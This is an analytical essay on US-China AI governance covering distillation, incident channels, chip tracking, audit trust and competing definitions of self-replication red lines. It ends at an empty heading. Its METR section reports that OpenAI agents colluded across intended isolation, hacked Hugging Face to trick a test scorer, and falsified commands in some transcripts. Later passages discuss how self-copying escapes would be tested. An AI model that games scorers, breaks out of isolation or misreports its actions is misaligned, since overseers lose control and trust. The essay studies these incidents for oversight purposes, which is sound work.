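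Trump is more open to limits he negotiates himself. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said they both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

Americans also fear that restraint would give China the lead. In May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw AI as a winner-take-all race. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

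Past dealings with China add to the worry. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and so wins larger concessions. Washington now believes the agreements on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on hacking put American companies at a disadvantage. Some Americans also doubt that China is as uninterested in human-level AI as it claims. Matt Sheehan, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, says people in the field wonder whether its stated focus on practical applications hides a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere".

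The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models makes the fear more concrete. In *distillation*, a company sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The company gains some of the leading model's ability without paying for all the research and computing behind it. In April 2026 the White House science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models and of stripping out safety protections in the process. It did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing this.

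On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, went further and accused six companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns". The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless, The Straits Times reported.

If the agencies are right, distillation strengthens the American case against limits on training. Suppose an American developer uses 100 units of computation to train a model and a rival copies much of its ability using five. A duty to declare every run above 50 units would cover the American developer and miss the rival. A check on training data might expose the copying, but engineers are further from building a reliable check for training than for inference. But distillation also weakens the case for racing. If rivals can copy a leading model with little computation,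 racing ahead gains a shorter lead than its supporters expect, and the United States would give up less by accepting a limit.

One limit can't both preserve the American lead and give the lead to China, so the Chinese and American fears make more sense if each side has a different agreement in mind. Chinese critics expect Americans to write the rules and hold China to them, while American critics expect China to sign and then cheat. Verification answers the American fear better, because inspections would make it harder for China to cheat. But they would also make it harder for China to escape an unfair rule, so a Chinese official who distrusts the rule has a reason to oppose better inspections as well.

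### What the two governments have agreed

So far the United States and China have agreed only on steps that don't change the balance of power. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement covers only that decision, so AI could still help detect an incoming missile or advise the officers who report it. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement also gave neither government a way to check the other's compliance.

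Official talks resumed in September 2026, when the two governments held their first AI dialogue under the new arrangement as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

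On 10 November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the US and China had talked at a technical level but had nothing to announce, and called the subject "still a work in progress", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*. The same day, Bessent said he expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). That would help each government test its own companies' models, but it would not let either test the other's. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

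The two governments set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Neither appears to have announced that the meeting took place or reported its outcome.

The only new understanding on AI that month came from the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. No written statement released after the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement may have been possible because it had, as Bessent told CNBC, "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

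### Why these steps are not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), Erica Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel as *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and help them communicate. Such measures, which the United States and the Soviet Union used during the Cold War, are meant to reduce tension and the risk that an accident or a misreading leads to a conflict neither side wants. Lonergan distinguishes the dialogue and the channel from arms control because they would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power, and they come with no verification or enforcement.

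Such measures may need little trust to set up. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Dong's at Tsinghua, says that the incident channel requires only that both sides admit to shared vulnerabilities. Using the channel takes more trust. Suppose Beijing warns Washington that an AI agent has escaped from a Chinese laboratory and is attacking American power companies. Washington has to decide whether this is an honest warning or cover for a deliberate attack, with little evidence besides Beijing's word. Tamper-evident records from the laboratory would help, but the September agreement does not oblige China to provide them.

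A channel also fails if nobody answers. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks the incident channel would be easy to set up but doubts the two governments would use it effectively. He also expects it to do little to reduce competition, and notes that it leaves out the companies that build the models.

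### What joint design could change

Dong wants scientists from rival countries to design the tests together, which would answer much of her own complaint about American standards. Chinese and American scientists could jointly define what counts as a frontier system, publish their reasons for choosing the threshold and let evaluators from either country repeat the test. American companies could then no longer benefit from a threshold that only Americans had chosen.

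But a jointly designed threshold also needs someone with the power to adopt it. Asia Society finds that neither government has a single body with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models from the leading American developers under voluntary agreements, but it can't stop a release. In June 2026 officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no clearly empowered evaluator of advanced models.

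Joint standards would not settle who gets access to a model like Mythos, which many in the AI industry and the US government regard as a powerful cyberweapon. A Chinese bank might have an excellent safety record and want the model only to find holes in its own software. US officials would still worry that Chinese intelligence could use the same model to find holes in American software. A fairer safety test would not help the bank, because it would lose access over its country's rivalry with the United States.

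Export controls raise the same difficulty. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent defends the controls and says the United States "must stay ahead". Agreed definitions could make it harder to present such controls as neutral safety measures, but Washington could still keep the controls just to slow China down.

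A bilateral agreement would partly meet Trump's objection to outside control, since no rule could take effect without American consent. Once in effect, though, the agreement would have to take some decisions away from both governments to restrain either.

Even a jointly written rule can affect the two countries unequally. For example, a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help terrorists make a pathogen would be worded only in terms of danger, but Chinese companies would have to change their business more, because leading Chinese developers often publish their weights while the leading American companies usually keep theirs private. Beijing might still accept the ban, because it doesn't want to help terrorists either. Asia Society suggests that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse may be the most manageable early subject for technical exchanges, since neither government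 wants those capabilities to spread to third parties.

A limit on training has much larger effects on power, because it stops countries from building models they would otherwise have built. Here a trade might help more than joint design. For example, a limit might be worth 5 more to the United States than an open race, but 2 less to China. If Washington also relaxed some chip controls, and this made the United States lose 1 and China gain 3, the United States would still come out 4 ahead and China 1 ahead. The Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted to talk about export controls, and the new AI dialogue already takes place within the trade talks.

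Thorbecke argues against such a bargain. She wants safety talks kept separate from economic competition, because promises about dangers that cross borders should not be traded for chips or tariffs. Her worry is reasonable, since a safety promise made in exchange for chips could collapse in the next trade dispute. But keeping the two separate leaves no obvious way to compensate the side that a training limit would weaken.

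Compensation is possible only if the limit produces a benefit that both sides can share, such as a lower risk of disaster. If each government cares only about being ahead, no trade can leave both better off. Trump came close to that view when he told reporters after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", though he announced the joint guardrails at the same press conference.

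## What still has to be trusted

A sceptic could say that verification moves the need for trust rather than removing it. Suppose the United States and China want an agreement and both think its rules are fair. Chinese inspectors then report that a data centre in Texas ran only inference all month. Beijing no longer has to take the American operator's word, but it has to trust that the sensors worked, that nobody had tampered with the chips that analysed the readings, and that the inspectors were honest.

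### The argument that checking only moves trust

The accounting professor Michael Power made this argument about audits in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread from company accounts to British hospitals, schools and universities because governments wanted to rely less on the judgement of professionals. Power argued that governments came to rely instead on auditors, whose work outsiders also found hard to judge. A clean audit looks the same whether the organisation is sound or the auditor missed something. Auditors also tend to examine an organisation's control systems more than its actual work. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI developer followed its safety procedure without learning whether the model is safe.

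The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a related point in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. People can back a doubted guarantee with a second one, and the second with a third, but a longer chain is no better unless it ends with a source worth trusting. O'Neill wanted people to place trust well, by asking questions and checking the answers, rather than trust blindly. She also thought deception damaged trust more than secrecy did. Dong's proposal fits this view, since it would make lying harder while letting developers keep their secrets.

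The historian Theodore Porter explained in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that people who distrust each other like fixed rules because they won't accept each other's judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, made its cost-benefit calculations more uniform when rival agencies and companies attacked its decisions on dams. Experts with a more secure reputation, such as Victorian actuaries, could insist on using their own judgement. Compute limits and test scores may appeal to Washington and Beijing because they distrust each other too, but somebody still has to judge what to measure.

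Supporters of verification can accept all this and reply that some kinds of trust are easier to justify than others. A sensor has one narrow job, and engineers can test it, open it and replace it if they have doubts. A rival's intentions are much harder to examine and may change when its leader does.

Mechanisms can also back each other up. Suppose a verdict depends on five components, each with a 5 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. The chance that all five are sound is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If a second supplier makes a duplicate of each component, and a false result gets through only when both copies are flawed, the chance of a sound verdict rises to about 99 per cent, assuming the two suppliers' flaws are unrelated. A second promise from the same government adds no such protection, because if the government is lying, both promises are false.

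Rival governments also have an answer to O'Neill's regress that ordinary people lack. Beijing and Washington can each end their chain of guarantees with their own equipment and staff, as in Cankaya's sealed room, so they don't need a source they both trust. A citizen who wonders whether a chatbot is safe has no laboratory and has to rely on somebody else's evaluation. Political leaders are partly in the same position, since few could check a hash and most would have to believe their own specialists.

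### Why neither side may accept the other's chip

Even if a rival publishes the design of its chip, reviewers might overlook a deliberate weakness in it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) raises this problem for the flexHEG device. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of putting such weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG.

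Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could design the device together and make each other justify every design choice, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. If they couldn't work together that closely, each bloc could supply its own security chip. Both chips would do the same work, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection, so the blocs might put it inside two protective cases, one made by each. These measures might raise the cost of the security features from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the AI chip's price.

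A sound design also has to be manufactured faithfully. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors pick one finished device in every thousand at random, test it thoroughly and compare images of its circuits with the design. If a saboteur slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. That could deter a state that needs many altered devices for a secret training run. But a spy who wants to steal a model may need only one, and the chance of picking it is 0.1 per cent.

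### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the leading AI chips. It asked Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a chip the company sold in China, and to provide supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The passages translated in Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) cite American statements as grounds for suspicion. US lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely was mature.

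Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Fortune, 2025). Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also opposed proposals to require remote off switches. Beijing could not rely on the denial, because it had no way to check it without finding out everything the chips could do.

The American proposal was real, however. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, was meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China. Knowing where chips are would also help inspectors find undeclared data centres. Location tracking may therefore be both verification, as an American official sees it, and surveillance, as a Chinese buyer may see it.

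A House committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The same month, an industry association that includes Nvidia objected that the bill's requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia has not confirmed Foster's account. If Foster is right, governments should be careful about relying on a supplier to tell them which checks are possible.

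Nvidia changed its position on 30 November 2026, announcing that companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing ("neoclouds") would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for US government audits. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed that week to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

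Nvidia's tracking software estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* explains. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a signal from a server in Singapore reaches a chip and returns within four milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 400 kilometres away. A round trip to Shanghai would need nearly 40 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but couldn't make the signal travel faster.

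The physics is reliable, but the verifier also has to know which chip answered. If chips identify themselves with secret keys, a smuggler who copied a key could use a machine in Singapore to answer for a chip in Shanghai. The software also runs on machines that the customer controls. A visit to the data centre would be a good check, because inspectors could compare the chips on the racks with the reported list.

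Beijing's fear of remote shutdown is also more reasonable than it was in 2025. The Chip Security Act would let Washington learn where chips are but not disable them. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year, which would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. Whoever issued the licences could presumably stop a chip by withholding one. Aarne and Petrie think one bloc could design the protective case for the other's chips, but not the processor that controls the licences, because a deliberate flaw in that processor could let the designer restrict those chips.

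China has responded partly by relying less on foreign chips. In late 2025 it barred them from state-funded data centres, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a report by The Next Web (*Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports*, 2026). As China uses more of its own chips, American tracking will cover less of its computing. A treaty would then have to cover chips made by companies such as Huawei, and the United States would have as much reason to doubt location reports from those chips as China has to doubt reports from Nvidia's.

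### METR's six days at OpenAI

Chips can record what happened in a data centre, but people usually have to work out why a model behaved as it did. After agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August to fill gaps in their data.

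METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The agents were taking a hacking test, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

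The investigators had more access than outsiders usually get. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. But they had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves, and they could not run the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and that its own researchers could not use it either.

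OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out an incident in which agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed questions excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. They also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, which METR had named only weeks earlier as a central question for such investigations, according to The Decoder.

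To check whether the transcripts were complete, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent writing each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, though many of their transcripts were missing small parts. This is a good way to check evidence that a company supplies, because anyone who wanted to hide an agent would have to remove it from both the transcripts and the board. It would not detect agents that communicated only elsewhere.

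The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim in tampering was to fool the scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. An evaluator therefore has to consider deception by the model as well as by the company.

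The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes and sometimes accepted the attackers' view of events. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

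An evaluator could test such a tool by hiding known violations in the transcripts. If the tool found all 60 planted violations, the evaluator could use the 3/*n* rule for random samples to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of similar violations. The test would provide little evidence of how well the tool detects unfamiliar kinds of violation, or how well it works on a model that recognised the planted ones.

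METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general terms of the work, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. These disclosures make the report more credible, but readers still have to trust METR about what OpenAI removed.

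### Who picks, who pays and who publishes

METR's report came from a single investigation after an incident. Dario Amodei has since pledged, in a September 2026 essay, that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem as it develops instead of reconstructing it from records weeks later. But they might become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day, and either company can withdraw its pledge because it is voluntary.

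On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Each company is to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, and then have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether they work. A committee of the company's board receives the reports (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord as telling companies to "police yourselves". The accord provides no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

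Illinois has gone further. Under a law signed in July 2026, large developers of advanced models must have an independent third party audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | Who may publish |
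|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation | OpenAI agreed to admit METR | METR took no fee but used OpenAI's credits | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | Each company decides whom to admit | Depends on the terms with each evaluator | Depends on the same terms |
| White House accord | Each company | Left to each company | Reports go to a board committee |
| Illinois law | The developer | The developer, which hires the auditor | The law sets rules for publishing results |

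In every case the company has a say in who examines it, and this matters even if all the candidates are honest. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw. An auditor picked at random would have that same 20 per cent chance. But there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one of the five would miss the flaw, and if the company could guess which one, it would hire that auditor. A public body could prevent this by collecting a fee from developers and assigning the auditors itself.

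The Illinois law also illustrates Power's worry about audits of control systems. Developers must publish and follow their own plans for managing catastrophic risks, according to DLA Piper (2026). An auditor checking compliance could find that a company followed a weak plan perfectly. The law's strongest advantage is that developers can't simply withdraw from it, as they could from a pledge or the accord. It also sets rules for auditors' access and for reporting and publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

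Government evaluators would be less dependent on the companies, but outsiders also need to be able to check the evaluators. In September 2026, a coalition of AI policy groups asked Trump to publish the government's confidential framework for reviewing advanced models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). An agreement between the two countries would probably require evaluators from both to examine the same evidence, with neither country able to choose or dismiss the other's team.

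### What each part requires people to believe

Verification moves trust, but much of it goes to things that someone else can test. Two beliefs are especially hard to test: that a state has no hidden data centres, and that an evaluator would publish unfavourable findings about a company that could refuse it access next time. An evaluator's record of critical reports would be some evidence, but the company may have changed or stopped other reports before anyone outside saw them.

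| Component | Belief required | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Security chip | It has no hidden flaw that changes the result | Run the same work on the other side's chip, and examine a random sample of finished chips |
| Location report | The answer came from the chip named in the report | Visit randomly chosen sites and compare the chips with the list |
| Network tap | It records all the traffic and sends out only what the parties agreed | Send known test traffic through it, and give the operator a copy of everything that leaves |
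| Inspectors | They report honestly and do not spy | Use mixed teams whose members watch each other |
| Company records | They are complete and nobody has altered them | Compare them with a separate record, as METR did |
| Outside evaluator | It would report a serious problem | Have a second evaluator repeat part of the work, and publish the terms and funding |
| Evaluator's AI tools | They do not lie or overlook violations | Plant known violations, and repeat the analysis with another company's model |
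| Safety test | A low score means a low risk | Have a separate team try to make the model do what the test says it can't |
| List of data centres | There are no important sites missing | Compare it with chip sales, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers' reports |

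## Who sets the red lines

A verifier could learn exactly what a model did in a test if every chip, sensor and inspector were trustworthy, but somebody would still have to decide which results break the rule. Most governments and companies could accept the principle that an AI system should not copy itself without permission. Inspectors need a more specific limit to check, though, and how that limit is defined determines which models cross it.

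### One model, two verdicts

One possible red line is "no AI system may copy itself without authorisation", because a model running on machines that nobody knows about would be hard to shut down. Before anyone can test a model against this rule, the parties have to define copying and authorisation, and agree on the test environment, what help evaluators may give the model, and what success rate they will tolerate.

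In the clearest case of copying, a model moves its weights to another machine and starts running there. An agent might also start ten helpers on the same model to finish a job sooner, which moves no weights and may be harmless. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, also covers the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability. Under that definition, a model that trained its own successor without permission would break the rule even if it copied no files.

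What counts as authorisation is just as unsettled. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep a website running, and the agent starts a second copy of itself when the first one crashes. The user's instruction might count as permission, or the rule might require a named person to approve each copy. The parties also have to decide whether a user can give permission at all, or whether only the developer or a government can.

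Evaluators would test escapes on an imitation network, because nobody wants to test them on the open internet. Leaving the model's weights in an unprotected folder tests whether it can copy itself, while reproducing the developer's passwords and alarms tests whether it could also get past that company's security. Evaluators might also give the model a cloud account or repair a broken tool, which makes the test easier, but in a real escape the model might find a human accomplice who would do the same. A model may succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so the parties also need to agree on how many successes are too many.

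Here are two sets of answers, with invented results for a single model.

| | Regulator who fears that someone will steal the model | Regulator who asks whether the developer can run it safely |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Any new running copy, or a new system of similar ability | The model's weights running outside the developer's control |
| Authorisation | A named person approves each copy | General instructions from the operator are enough |
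| Test environment | Weights in an unprotected folder | A replica of the developer's network and its security |
| Human help | A cloud account and repairs to broken tools | None |
| Tolerated successes | None in 100 attempts | Up to 5 in 100 |
| Result | 62 unauthorised copies in 100 attempts | 2 in 100 |
| Verdict | Line crossed | Line not crossed |

Both regulators are being reasonable. A regulator who fears theft has to test the model without the developer's alarms and with some help, because a thief would not install the alarms and might help the model. The other regulator sees little reason to ban a service just because its model can escape from a folder that the developer would never leave unprotected.

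The second regulator would reach the opposite verdict if it tolerated one success instead of five. The verdict also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Two successes in 100 attempts are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 6 per cent. That result is too uncertain for a developer to prove that the rate is below 5 per cent, or for an accuser to prove that it is above 5 per cent. IDAIS puts the burden on developers, but a government whose companies build the most advanced models might prefer to put it on accusers. Even a low rate can be too high for a popular service. If its agents had 1,000 comparable opportunities a day, a rate of 2 per cent would mean about 20 daily escapes.

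Published versions of the rule also differ in ways that matter. Under the IDAIS version, no system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". One example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched in September 2025, would prohibit systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization". Suppose a model can copy itself only after an operator enters a secret key, but then does all the work itself. This satisfies the campaign's version because the model can't act without authorisation, but it arguably breaks the IDAIS version because the model needs no human assistance.

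The campaign also cites a forecast that AI systems might be able to replicate on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027. Forecasts like this also depend on how replication is defined, because a model could pass the test with the unprotected folder years before it could get past a well-defended network.

The technical tools become useful once the parties have agreed on the definitions. A hash can show whether the test environment has changed, and an attestation can show that evaluators ran the agreed test on the released model. Either regulator's verdict could be verified this way, but the two verdicts would still conflict.

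### What the proposals specify

People who have proposed international red lines have mostly left such definitions to others. The IDAIS scientists came closest to a list of rules. Besides self-copying, they named power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, autonomous cyberattacks that do serious damage, and deception of designers or regulators. Several of these limits depend on imprecise words such as "unduly" and "substantially". The scientists recognised this problem and asked for methods to make the red lines testable before there was a meaningful risk of a model crossing them.

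They also proposed that each country register AI models and training runs above a set level of computation or ability, a measure governments could check sooner. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* (2024). They presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The officials' enthusiasm did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

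The Global Call has far more signatories and is less specific. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai. It asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operational and strongly enforced by then. Its organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, give examples that range from nuclear launch decisions to child safety, but the campaign doesn't endorse any of them. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* mocks it for leaving the hard part to governments. The criticism is fair, but if the campaign had defined the red lines itself, it would probably have won fewer signatures, and it would have had no authority to impose its definitions.

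On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for independent verification and for "agreed red lines" among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains (quoted in Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*). His choice of countries is the most useful part of the proposal because it would bring in the states that make chips and chipmaking equipment, which have some power to enforce a limit. But it would leave out most of the world's governments, which would also suffer from a disaster. According to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete* (2026), countries were bringing competing proposals to the Human Rights Council at the time.

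Two weeks later Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It calls for mandatory testing before release, evaluation by outsiders with enough access, and shared reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross defined thresholds. Hindustan Times (2026) notes that the call doesn't specify those thresholds and is not binding.

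Stubb would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments wary of the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Both decisions made the call easier to sign but left out two of the things governments most need to negotiate.

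At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states "to begin discussions" on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include coordinated testing, minimum requirements for transparency and independent oversight of the most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. Guterres also wants comparable assessments and common terminology, without assuming that one model of regulation suits every country (WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026)). Common terminology matters because regulators can use the same words differently, which was the main reason the two in the table disagreed.

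| Proposal | Who supports it | What an inspector could check now |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS statement, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists | Registration of large training runs, once a government sets the level |
| Global Call, September 2025 | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | Nothing until governments choose the red lines |
| Türk's proposal, 7 September 2026 | The UN human rights chief | Nothing until the countries concerned agree on limits |
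| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | Leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission | Whether a developer tested a model, but not whether the result was acceptable |
| Guterres's appeal, 23 November 2026 | The UN Secretary-General | Nothing until governments write the framework |

The scientists named the most definite limits but can't bind anyone to them. The politicians named none, understandably, since a president who signs a numerical threshold may later have to enforce it against a domestic company. Governments have been more precise when a limit required little sacrifice, as when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

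### The end-of-2026 deadline

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the leaders' call as of 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The call remained open to new signatures. The week before, Trump had said that warnings of AI destroying humanity were "a HOAX", according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

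A group of smaller countries could go ahead without the great powers. The Global Call's organisers point to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which became binding even though the largest military powers refused to join. That treaty at least stopped its members from using mines, but most signatories of the leaders' call have no company that could build one of the most advanced models, so a ban on building such models would restrain very little. Their best leverage is probably access to their markets. IDAIS proposed making market access depend on meeting global standards, and French president Emmanuel Macron has since suggested something similar for his initiative, the Paris Call.

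Unusually, companies signed the Paris Call of November 2026 alongside governments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to set up ways of interrupting the models, as ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports. An evaluator could test whether a shutdown mechanism works in the developer's own data centres, but the mechanism might not stop a copy of the model that had already left them. By 23 November, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. CeSIA, one of the organisers of the Global Call, thinks the Paris Call lacks effective enforcement.

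None of this amounts to the operational, enforceable agreement that the Global Call wanted by the end of 2026, which is now out of reach in practice. In late November, Guterres was still asking governments to begin talks, with a framework to follow within a year, and he leaves office at the end of December. The campaign's own plan for 2026 was more modest. It suggested that by the end of the year states might propose a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers might launch treaty talks. Governments could still take such a step in December. The leaders' call came close, but it asked states to explore an institution and did not open treaty negotiations.

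The Berlin group AlgorithmWatch thinks waiting for a world agreement is a mistake. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that talks would take years while companies carried on, and that Europe and the United States could already use existing laws to punish irresponsible developers (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). This is a good argument for enforcing those laws now, but enforcing them doesn't help the United States and China restrain each other, because neither can prosecute most of the other's developers.

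### Limits that companies set for themselves

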